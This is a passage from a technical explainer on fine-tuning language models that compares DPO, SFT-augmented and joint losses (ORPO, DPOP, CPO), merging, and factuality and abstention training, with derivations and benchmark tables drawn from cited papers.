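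$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\bigr]$$

Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss adds almost no computation, because DPO already computes the chosen answer's log-probability. The term is meant to counter likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer loses probability while its margin over the rejected answer grows.

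For a single pair, let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and let w = βσ(−βm) be DPO's weight on the pair at margin m. The training step then moves the parameters along

$$(w+\alpha)\,g_c-w\,g_r$$

A small step of size ε changes the chosen answer's log-probability by approximately

$$\varepsilon\bigl[(w+\alpha)\lVert g_c\rVert^2-w\,g_c\cdot g_r\bigr]$$

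Without the SFT term, this change is negative whenever g_c · g_r is larger than ‖g_c‖². That happens when lowering the rejected answer drags the chosen one down by more than the direct push raises it. Changing β alters w and hence the size of the step, but not its sign. With the SFT term, the chosen answer rises whenever

$$\frac{\alpha}{w}>\frac{g_c\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}-1$$

Suppose the ratio on the right is 1.5 and β is 0.1, so w starts at 0.05. DPO alone lowers the probability of the chosen answer. With α = 0.05, the left side starts at 1 and the right side is 0.5, so the probability rises from the first step. With α = 0.005, the probability falls until w drops below 0.01, at a margin of about 22. The SFT term eventually outweighs the DPO term because w shrinks as the margin grows, while α stays the same.

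This calculation covers one preference pair at a time. Updates from other pairs can still lower the chosen answer's probability through shared parameters, so the SFT term steadily pushes that probability up but can't guarantee that it will keep rising. Good pairs are also still necessary, as Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment showed.

### The SFT term as a guard against uncertain rewards

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same joint loss starting from a different problem. Many reward functions fit a finite set of comparisons about equally well, and they disagree most about answers unlike any in the data. A model trained to maximise one of these functions may drift towards answers that score highly only because the function overestimates their reward.

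Their solution is to choose the model that does best under an unfavourable reward function. For each candidate model π, an imaginary adversary picks a reward r that fits the comparisons reasonably well but gives π little advantage over a baseline answer y_b:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r}\Bigl\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)-r(x,y_b)-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\bigr]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r)\Bigr\}$$

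Here y is an answer from π, L_BT is the loss of the Bradley-Terry model on the recorded preferences, and η sets how much the adversary cares about lowering the reward. Under certain conditions, the maximum and minimum can change places. Substituting the expression for r from the derivation of DPO then leaves

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)\bigr]$$

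With the chosen answers as the baseline, this is DPO plus an SFT term of weight α = ηβ. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting model can fall short of any competing model, provided that the data cover the competitor's answers well enough. The bound shrinks as 1/√N with N preference pairs, so four times as many pairs would roughly halve it. The proof assumes that the true reward belongs to the class of reward functions considered and that training finds the exact optimum, and neither is certain for a neural network.

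Their experiments used η = 0.005. By the formula, the SFT term then starts at only 1% of DPO's weight on a new pair and matches it when βm reaches about 5.3. Even so, the chosen answers ended with notably higher log-probabilities than under DPO alone, though the gains in quality were modest. The table also includes benchmark averages from *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), which tested the same kind of combination on Llama 3.

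| Test and starting model | DPO | DPO with an SFT term |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Mistral 7B | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| MT-Bench, Gemma 7B | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Gemma 7B | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| Benchmark average, Llama-3-8B base | 59.7 | 59.5 |
| Benchmark average, Llama-3-8B Instruct | 62.1 | 64.2 |

AlpacaEval 2 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 and adjusts for length. None of these results shows a large drop from adding the SFT term, so it is a low-risk precaution when the chosen answers are sound. If those answers contain invented links or needless refusals, the term directly trains the model to reproduce them. Yan and colleagues, who also propose adding an SFT loss, describe a trade-off between stabilising DPO and staying close to preference learning.

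### ORPO, DPO-Positive and other joint losses

ORPO combines the two kinds of training without a reference model or a separate SFT stage. It works with the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, p̄, so that long answers don't automatically score lower:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log\bar p_c-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\bar p_c}{1-\bar p_c}-\log\frac{\bar p_r}{1-\bar p_r}\right),\qquad \bar p=\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right)$$

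The first term is the SFT loss averaged over the T tokens. The second compares the odds of the two answers and is meant to stop the rejected answer's probability from rising along with the chosen one's. Hong and colleagues used λ between 0.1 and 0.25.

If p̄ is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67. With λ = 0.1, ORPO's comparison term then adds 0.05 to an SFT loss of 0.69. The gradient weights the chosen answer's average log-probability by 1.08 and the rejected answer's by −0.07. ORPO with these settings is mostly SFT, which helps explain why the two performed almost equally in the code-completion experiment described earlier.

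Hong and colleagues' formula divides by 1 − p̄, so the odds strengthen the gradient when an answer's probability is high, although they write that this happens when it is low. This is useful for rejected answers, because the penalty is strongest for those the model is likely to give.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the reference model and adds a penalty inside the DPO loss:

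$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\bigl[\Delta(y_c)-\Delta(y_r)-\mu\max\bigl(0,-\Delta(y_c)\bigr)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

The penalty applies only when the chosen answer is less probable than it was under the reference model. Suppose training has lowered the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and the rejected answer's by 10. With β = 0.1, this margin of 8 reduces the ordinary DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.37. With μ = 5, the penalty of 10 lowers the bracketed term from 8 to −2, and the loss rises to 0.80. The penalty disappears only when the chosen answer regains its reference probability. The loss is then ordinary DPO again, whereas an SFT term would keep pushing the answer's probability above its starting level.

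Three other joint losses drop the reference model and pair a simple comparison with an SFT term:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}&=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\bigr)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC-HF}}&=\max\bigl(0,\ \delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\bigr)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}}&=\max\bigl(0,\ \log\bar p_r-\log\bar p_c\bigr)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\end{aligned}$$

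SLiC-HF stops pushing the two answers apart once the chosen one leads by δ, and RRHF stops as soon as it leads at all. After that, only the SFT term contributes to the loss, so both methods are less likely to keep lowering the rejected answer's probability.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compared these losses on AlpacaEval 2. In the base column, training started from a Mistral 7B model after SFT on public data, and in the other column it started from Mistral's released chat model.

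| Method | SFT term | Mistral base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| CPO | Yes | 9.8% | 23.8% |
| SLiC-HF | Yes | 10.9% | 24.1% |
| RRHF | Yes | 11.6% | 25.3% |
| ORPO | Yes | 14.7% | 24.5% |
| DPO | No | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | No | 21.5% | 32.1% |

Meng and colleagues designed SimPO, which compares average token log-probabilities and requires the chosen answer to score higher than the rejected one by a set margin. No method with an SFT term beat plain DPO in the table. These results can't show that the SFT term does harm, because they cover chat quality rather than truthfulness or safety, and the losses differ in other ways too. They are still evidence against assuming that a joint loss automatically improves results. A later section covers ORPO's weakness on unfamiliar harmful prompts.

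### Joint training against forgetting

The joint losses above take their SFT examples from the preference pairs. A developer may instead have a separate set of demonstrations and want DPO to preserve what the model learned from them. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) argues that training in sequence is a poor way to do this, because each stage optimises only its own loss. It also argues that the KL penalty behind DPO doesn't solve the problem, because the preference data come from a different distribution than the demonstrations.

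For some pairs of datasets, DPO followed by SFT provably leaves a weighted sum of the two losses well above its minimum, however long each stage runs. If training instead switches between the losses at random, the gap shrinks roughly as log T/√T after T steps. The proof assumes a simplified model with fixed features and shows only that such datasets exist. It covers DPO before SFT, which is the reverse of the usual order.

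Minimising the weighted sum directly takes a lot of computation, because every step has to process both kinds of data. Fernando and colleagues propose two methods that need less. ALRIGHT chooses one of the losses at random for each step, with a probability that sets the balance between them. MAXRIGHT trains on whichever loss has the larger weighted gap from its best value, and saves time by comparing the gaps only every few steps.

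They tested the methods on Llama-3-8B with LoRA, using 24,000 instructions answered by GPT-4 and 6,000 human preference pairs from HH-RLHF. The table gives the range over three ways of balancing the losses. The win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4 Turbo preferred to the chosen answer in HH-RLHF.

| Training | MMLU (general knowledge) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 72.7–73.2% | 57–66% |
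| Weighted sum in every step | 72.3–73.5% | 82–88% |
| ALRIGHT | 72.7–75.5% | 86–88% |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4–74.2% | 84–87% |

The weighted sum took up to 58% longer than training in sequence, while ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT needed little extra time. The large gap in win rates is hard to interpret because GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and a version of GPT-4 judged the results, which gave an advantage to models that kept the style of their demonstrations. When asked what goes in a tackle box, the model trained in sequence gave a few fragments and an aside about taking a worm from a plastic container, whereas the other models gave orderly lists of fishing gear.

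That is consistent with forgetting, but the comparison leaves out SFT alone, which might have scored just as well. The joint methods could also stop early once they reached a target, while the sequential runs had no such rule. On MMLU the differences were small and inconsistent. The experiment supports checking whether DPO has damaged the SFT model's answers and alternating the losses if it has, but it doesn't show that alternating makes a model more truthful or safer.

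### Training separately and merging

PAFT avoids the question of order by running SFT and DPO separately from the same pretrained model. Each run produces a LoRA adapter (a set of changes to the model's parameters), and the developer then merges the two adapters. The runs can happen at the same time, and neither can overwrite the other's changes during training.

The difficulty is that the changes can cancel when merged. Pentyala and colleagues found that DPO left most parameters almost untouched, while SFT made small changes nearly everywhere. They therefore added a penalty on the total size of SFT's changes, δ:

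$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_1$$

This pushed more than 90% of the changes close to zero. The best results for Mistral came from TIES, a merging method that keeps only the largest changes in each adapter, chooses whether to increase or decrease each parameter, and averages the changes in that direction.

| Mistral 7B | Average of six benchmarks | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
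| Before training | 60.9% | 42.6% |
| SFT alone | 60.7% | 44.9% |
| DPO alone | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 63.5% | 50.8% |
| Merged with TIES, no penalty | 58.9% | 39.9% |
| Merged with TIES, with penalty | 65.2% | 54.5% |

Without the penalty, the merged model was less accurate than the pretrained one, including on TruthfulQA. Other merging methods depended less on the penalty. Simple averaging, for example, reached about 64% with or without it. The choice of merging method therefore matters a great deal, and a developer needs a separate set of test questions to choose one. Pentyala and colleagues compared five methods on the same benchmarks that they report, so their result for the best one is probably too high.

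On Llama-3-8B, merging reached 66.3% and training in sequence reached 58.8%. SFT alone reached 62.5%, so the second stage of sequential training made the model worse. The cause could be severe forgetting, or DPO settings that suited Mistral but not Llama. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) gives a further reason for caution, since merging did not reduce forgetting in its test with two models.

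Merging also complicates later fixes. If the merged model fails in use, more SFT may make it forget earlier training, and training a new adapter requires another merge. Pentyala and colleagues leave this problem open.

### When more SFT is enough

Some of DPO's advantage may come from the information in the rejected answers rather than from the loss. *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. The researchers turned mistakes in the model's own answers into new questions for SFT. If the model had mistaken a travel book for a recipe book, for example, the new data included "Is this a travel book?" (yes) and "Is this a recipe book?" (no). For longer answers, a language model such as GPT-4 found the mistakes and wrote the questions.

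The table gives the total improvement on three hallucination tests after training on 10,000 examples from each of three sources.

| Training | Book covers | Short captions | Long captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More SFT on the correct answers | −1.6 | +2.4 | +5.1 |
| DPO, correct answer over the model's own | +0.6 | +3.9 | +1.3 |
| Best DPO variant | +8.7 | +7.8 | +9.6 |
| SFT with questions about the mistakes | +8.9 | +9.9 | +11.8 |

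SFT on the correct answers alone mostly did worse than DPO. With the added questions, SFT matched or beat every DPO variant, and it needed only one model in memory. Part of the gain may come from the question format, since the added questions, like those in the POPE test, are yes-or-no questions about images. But the model also invented fewer objects in free descriptions, so it had learned more than how to answer such questions.

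The comparison was not quite equal, because the new questions gave SFT extra text and, for captions, help from a stronger model. Zhu and colleagues also found that preference training was still better at reducing the worst answers, which matters for safety.

For text models the evidence is mixed. More SFT on the chosen answers made Zephyr worse, but in the *Sequent-Prover* experiment the same kind of training improved consistency as much as DPO did. That experiment used only checked answers for SFT, whereas Zephyr used the highest-rated of four answers from various models. A developer who can identify exactly what is wrong with the rejected answers and write the corrections has a good reason to try SFT before preference training.

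### Reinforcement learning after DPO

Ai2's Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 follow SFT and DPO with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the program marks each one, and training makes the correct ones more probable. This stage needs only prompts and a reliable check, not demonstrations or preference pairs.

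Reinforcement learning comes last because it can only reinforce answers that the model already produces. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, only 8% of problems get a correct answer, and a method that compares each attempt with the average for that problem learns nothing from the rest. At a 30% success rate, 94% of problems get at least one correct answer. SFT and DPO can give the model that initial competence.

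Checking the final answer doesn't test whether the model should have refused a request or admitted that it didn't know, unless the developer builds those cases into the reward. Safety can also improve at one stage and decline at another, as it did in Olmo 3. Developers who use all three stages should run the same truthfulness and safety tests after each one, because a single score at the end can't show which stage caused a problem.

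### Starting values

The settings below are places to begin, mostly for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Setting | Starting value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SFT learning rate, full fine-tuning | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Tunstall and colleagues |
| DPO learning rate, full fine-tuning | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Tunstall and colleagues |
| Learning rate with LoRA, either loss | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Fernando and colleagues |
| β in DPO | 0.1 | Tunstall and colleagues |
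| Passes through the data | 1 for SFT, 1 to 3 for DPO | Tunstall and colleagues |
| λ in ORPO | 0.1 to 0.25 | Hong and colleagues |
| η for an SFT term in DPO | 0.005 | Liu and colleagues |

The learning rate for DPO is 40 times lower than for SFT. Using the SFT rate for a DPO run with full fine-tuning will probably change the model far too much. Higher rates can work for smaller models, and Feng and Yang used 5 × 10⁻⁶ for GPT-2. They also found that accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points as β went from 0.1 to 0.5, though their task was an easy case because it had only two labels.

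Values of β don't carry over between losses. SimPO works best with β between 2 and 2.5, because it averages log-probabilities over tokens, which gives much smaller numbers than DPO's. In DPO, a higher β makes the gradient from each pair fade at a smaller margin, which limits displacement but also how much the model learns. If the chosen answers are losing probability and the model's answers are getting worse, a lower learning rate or an SFT term is a sensible first change.

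## Training for truthfulness

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model less truthful. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li and colleagues trained Llama-7B and three Pythia models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) on about 100,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF. They ran SFT on the chosen answers, then applied either PPO or DPO to the resulting model. They tested the models before training and after each stage.

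| Test | Change over the whole training | Where most of it happened |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA accuracy | Fell by 25% on average | SFT |
| Agreement with stereotypes | Rose from under 40% to over 80% | SFT |
| Morally wrong actions the model failed to recognise | Fell from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | Both stages |
| Toxicity | No clear change | – |
| Leaks of private details | Rose by 12% | PPO or DPO |

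The 25% and 12% are relative changes, so a 25% fall would take a TruthfulQA score of 40% down to 30%.

The stereotype and ethics results may have the same cause. In the stereotype test, the model has to say whether it agrees with a biased statement, so "Yes" is the bad answer. In the ethics test, it has to say whether an action is morally wrong, and every action in the test is wrong, so "Yes" is always correct. A model that answered "Yes" more often would appear both more prejudiced and more ethical, so the ethics result can't show that the models' moral judgement improved. Li and colleagues attribute the stereotype result to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

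Toxicity barely changed, probably because SFT and preference training had opposite effects. SFT trained the models to imitate the chosen answers, about 5.7% of which were highly toxic. Preference training then moved the models away from toxic text, because a larger share of the rejected answers (8.6%) was highly toxic.

### Why general preferences need not reward truth

A preference loss measures how well a model matches raters' preferences and has no term for whether the preferred answers are true. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of Australia, where a rater may prefer a confident sentence that wrongly names Sydney to the single word "Canberra".

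Training on preferences can make a model less truthful even if raters value truth. Suppose that, in the Bradley-Terry model, being correct adds 1 to an answer's hidden score and being confident and detailed adds 1.5. A confident, detailed falsehood then scores 0.5 higher than a plain correct answer and wins 62% of comparisons. A model trained on those choices becomes less truthful because it learns the raters' preferences correctly.

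That can't be the whole explanation for Li and colleagues' result, because most of the fall in truthfulness came during SFT, which doesn't use comparisons. SFT may have contributed by training the models on facts they hadn't already learned, a problem other researchers have studied directly.

Experiments on models this old and small can show that the standard procedure doesn't guarantee truthfulness, but they can't show how large the effect is in current models. Even before fine-tuning, Pythia 1.4B failed to repeat any of the listed options on 8% of TruthfulQA questions, so its score partly reflects trouble with the format. The SFT learning rate for the two largest models was 2 × 10⁻⁸, a thousandth of the starting value in the previous section. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models, but most versions of InstructGPT became slightly more truthful.

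Qwen2.5-14B, a newer model, showed a similar drop. When Chaduvula and colleagues ran SFT on it, its accuracy on a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA fell from 50.0% to 37.1%. Ordinary DPO without that SFT stage lowered accuracy only to 47.2%.

### SFT on facts the model doesn't know

When a demonstration states a fact that the model has never learned, SFT still trains the model to assert it. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects the model's recall of facts it already knew, using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions such as who founded a company.

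To find out what the model knew, the researchers asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. A fact counted as well known if the most probable answer was right all ten times, partly known if it was right only sometimes, weakly known if only sampled answers were ever right, and unknown if every answer was wrong. They then ran SFT on datasets of equal size, each containing facts from only one category.

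| Facts used for training | Accuracy on all test questions, stopping early | Accuracy on all test questions, after 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Partly known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

Long training on unknown facts made the model give wrong answers to nearly half of the test questions whose answers it had known well, even though those questions were about different facts from the training questions. Training on partly known facts gave the best overall accuracy, probably because it taught the model to retrieve facts it held less firmly.

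The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so most of the damage came late in training. In runs that mixed known and unknown facts, a simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

If half the facts in the training set are new to the model, learning all of those new facts lowers its accuracy by about 4 percentage points. In one such run, accuracy fell from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes over the training set.

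Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. For example, training on where places are located could increase errors about who founded companies. Another possible cause is interference, in which storing new facts damages old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Ren and Sutherland similarly found that answers to one training question became more probable for others. The two explanations are compatible, and these experiments don't distinguish between them.

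A developer can stop training early or remove facts the model doesn't already know from the training data. In one experiment, removing them made almost no difference when training stopped early, but prevented most of the decline in performance that came with longer training. However, checking what the model knew required sampling 170 answers per question, and the method would need changes for long answers, which contain many facts. The experiment also covered only one model and only supervised fine-tuning.

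### Better facts can produce a worse model

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that the same problem occurs in longer text and that DPO could make it worse. They trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies. The training answers came from the model itself and from the same model with access to retrieved documents, which made its biographies more accurate. An automatic fact-checker counted the true and false claims in biographies of 183 people.

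| Training | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, but with retrieved documents | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on the model's own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, the model's more accurate biographies over its less accurate ones | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies written with documents over the model's own | 12.7 | 34.9 |

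The chosen biographies in the last row were more accurate than the rejected ones, yet training on these pairs raised the number of false claims by more than half. This is likely because the chosen biographies contained specific details the model had no way of knowing. DPO could therefore teach the model to supply such details without teaching it the facts. After this training, the model made about 48 claims per biography instead of 36, and fewer of them were true.

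When the model had written both answers, the accurate one contained mostly facts that the model already had some chance of producing. DPO could then make those facts more likely without requiring the model to learn new ones. This was the only training in the table that both added true claims and removed false ones.

### Building preference pairs from checked claims

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had developed this approach for biographies and medical questions. Their procedure needs no human labels:

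1. The model writes several answers to each prompt, ten per biography and six per medical question.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into separate claims, such as a person's year of birth.
3. A scoring method estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and the answer's score is the average.
4. Every two answers to the same prompt become a preference pair, with the higher-scoring answer as the chosen one.
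5. The model goes through SFT on all the answers, then DPO on the pairs.

The team tried two scoring methods. One checks each claim against Wikipedia, and the other uses the model's own confidence. To measure confidence, GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, a model answers it 20 times, and the score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. Confidence scoring needs no reference text, but gives a high score to any falsehood the model repeats consistently.

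The table shows the average number of true and false claims per answer for Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 Chat is the version Meta released after general preference training.

| Training | Biographies: true | Biographies: false | Medical answers: true | Medical answers: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
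| SFT, then DPO with confidence scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

DPO with Wikipedia scores at least halved the number of false claims and increased the number of true ones, so the improvement didn't come merely from writing less. Results with confidence scores were less consistent. On the older Llama 1, using them reduced false claims in biographies from 12.2 to 2.9, but it also reduced true ones from 13.8 to 10.6 and slightly increased false claims in medical answers.

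Since the Wikipedia checker both built the training pairs and scored the results, the model could have learned to exploit the checker's mistakes. But human checkers confirmed the improvement, rating 85% of the facts in the Llama 1 biographies as correct after DPO, up from 58% after SFT. The main drawback was that the text became less conversational and sometimes presented events out of order.

This experiment doesn't show that DPO is better than SFT on equally good data. The SFT stage used every sampled answer, including the inaccurate ones, whereas DPO also used the accuracy scores. SFT on only the most accurate answers would have been a fairer comparison.

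Another weakness of scoring whole answers is that DPO rewards any false sentences in the chosen answer along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) deals with this by checking each sentence, then training only on the true sentences in the chosen answer and the false ones in the rejected answer.

### Keeping a general assistant factual

A biography writer has to be accurate, but a general assistant also has to follow instructions and write fiction. So in their main experiment, Lin, Gao and colleagues changed the training data only for prompts that call for facts. They used Llama 2 70B and 3,200 instructions with human-written answers.

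In the SFT stage, they replaced the human answers to factual prompts with answers sampled from the pretrained model, so that SFT would introduce fewer unknown facts. In the DPO stage, they supplemented the usual pairs, ranked by general quality, with pairs of the model's own answers ranked by accuracy. The next table gives the average number of claims per biography.

| Training | True claims | False claims |
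|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model with example biographies | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Ordinary SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Ordinary SFT, then ordinary DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Ordinary SFT, then DPO on accuracy pairs only | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Factual SFT | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Factual SFT, then DPO on both kinds of pair | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Ordinary SFT doubled the number of false claims, and ordinary DPO added eight more. Much of the increase after DPO came with longer answers. Biographies became 22% longer and answers to general instructions 64% longer, because the model that ranked the pairs tended to rank more detailed answers higher.

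DPO on accuracy pairs alone reduced false claims but made the model worse at following instructions. A judge model picked its answers over those of the ordinary DPO model only 41% of the time. With factual data in both stages, that figure was 51%, so accuracy improved with no visible loss of helpfulness.

Even so, the final model made slightly more false claims in biographies than the ordinary SFT model. On two other sets of factual prompts, it made more true claims and fewer false ones than either ordinary model. Biographies of obscure people may be particularly hard. For a little-known actress, the final model wrote a shorter biography than the ordinary DPO model and made fewer mistakes, so part of what it learned was to leave out details it was unlikely to know.

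### Correcting the labels in existing preference data

Chaduvula and colleagues wanted to keep a general preference dataset and correct the pairs in which raters had favoured a falsehood. Their method, F-DPO, labels each answer as factual (h = 0) or hallucinated (h = 1). If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It then changes the DPO loss to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[m-\lambda(h_r-h_c)]\bigr)$$

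where m is the margin, and h_c and h_r are the labels of the chosen and rejected answers. If both answers have the same label, this is ordinary DPO. If only the chosen answer is factual, the loss subtracts λ from the margin, so the model has to separate the two answers much further.

The F-DPO paper recommends λ = 100. With β = 0.1 and a margin of 50, ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of less than 0.001, whereas F-DPO gives it 0.099. The F-DPO weight falls to about half that only when the margin reaches 100. Such large margins could increase likelihood displacement, so developers should track the log-probabilities of the chosen answers.

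The training set had 45,000 pairs, some with false answers that a language model had made by inserting errors into correct ones. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers. It also scored the factuality of the trained models' answers from 0 to 10, and a score below 5 counted as a hallucination. The table gives hallucination rates on held-out prompts from the same source and on the general prompts of AlpacaEval.

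| Model | Held-out: before | Held-out: DPO | Held-out: F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before | AlpacaEval: F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
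| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

On the held-out prompts, ordinary DPO increased hallucinations in five of the seven models, while F-DPO reduced them in six. For Qwen3-8B, swapping the mislabelled pairs only lowered DPO's hallucination rate from 30.2% to 28.0%. The change to the loss alone lowered it to 15.0%, and both together lowered it to 8.4%.

Qwen3-8B's fivefold improvement did not carry over to AlpacaEval, where its hallucination rate rose slightly. The held-out score also reflects more than factual accuracy. GPT-4o-mini gave 1 out of 10 for factuality to an answer that complied with a request to break a government agency's encryption, and 9 to a refusal. It also rated nearly half of Qwen3-8B's held-out answers as unhelpful or incomplete before training, compared with 12% after F-DPO. Some of the drop in hallucinations may therefore reflect safer or more complete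 answers.

On TruthfulQA, which doesn't depend on this judge, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%. Adding an SFT stage on factually correct answers before F-DPO gave 56.1%, and that SFT stage alone gave 39.3%, so SFT didn't help here even with accurate data. However, as an earlier section explained, the style of the options in this test can give away the true answer.

Chaduvula and colleagues did not count abstentions separately, so it is unknown whether, or by how much, F-DPO reduced the number of questions the model answered. The higher helpfulness scores suggest that the model wasn't simply refusing to answer.

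### Teaching a model to say it doesn't know

The methods described so far are mainly meant to make the model's claims more accurate. A developer can also reduce false statements by training the model to abstain, but the model will give fewer right answers if it abstains on questions it could have answered correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues tried this with SFT. In a training set where half the facts were unknown to the model, they replaced the answers to questions about those facts with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right.

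| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the original answers | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 36 | 22 | 41 |

The model gave about 35 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered no longer fell with further training. This fits research by Kang and colleagues, cited by Gekhman and colleagues, showing that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions the way such questions were answered in its training data.

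In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared SFT and DPO as ways to train a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat each question in the TriviaQA dataset ten times. If all ten answers were right, they counted the question as known and used one of those answers as the demonstration. Otherwise, the demonstration was a fixed statement that the model wasn't sure.

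For DPO, the team first ran SFT on half the questions, then made preference pairs from the other half. They ranked a correct answer above an admission of ignorance on known questions, and an admission of ignorance above a wrong answer on unknown ones. The loss also included a small SFT term. The results below are shares of all the questions. The team did not train on Natural Questions, which is a set of real Google searches.

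| Method | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: correctly declined | Natural Questions: right | Natural Questions: correctly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking the model to admit ignorance | 37.4% | 29.6% | 19.8% | 41.7% |
| SFT | 28.6% | 46.2% | 15.9% | 54.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 20.9% | 45.6% |

SFT made the model too cautious. On TriviaQA it answered only about 35% of the questions, with 29% right and 6% wrong, and needlessly declined another 19%. The preference pairs for known questions corrected this by training the model not to say it didn't know an answer when it did. DPO recovered almost 11 points of right answers and lost fewer than 8 points of correct abstentions.

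On Natural Questions, SFT did better overall, with 69.9% of questions answered correctly or rightly declined, compared with 66.5% for DPO. The model could correctly answer fewer of these questions, so caution was an advantage. The better method therefore depends on how often users ask questions the model can't answer.

These figures understate how many correct answers are lost when the model abstains. A question that the model had answered correctly nine times out of ten still counted as unknown, so declining it counted as a success. Lowering the threshold for counting a question as known made the model answer more questions.

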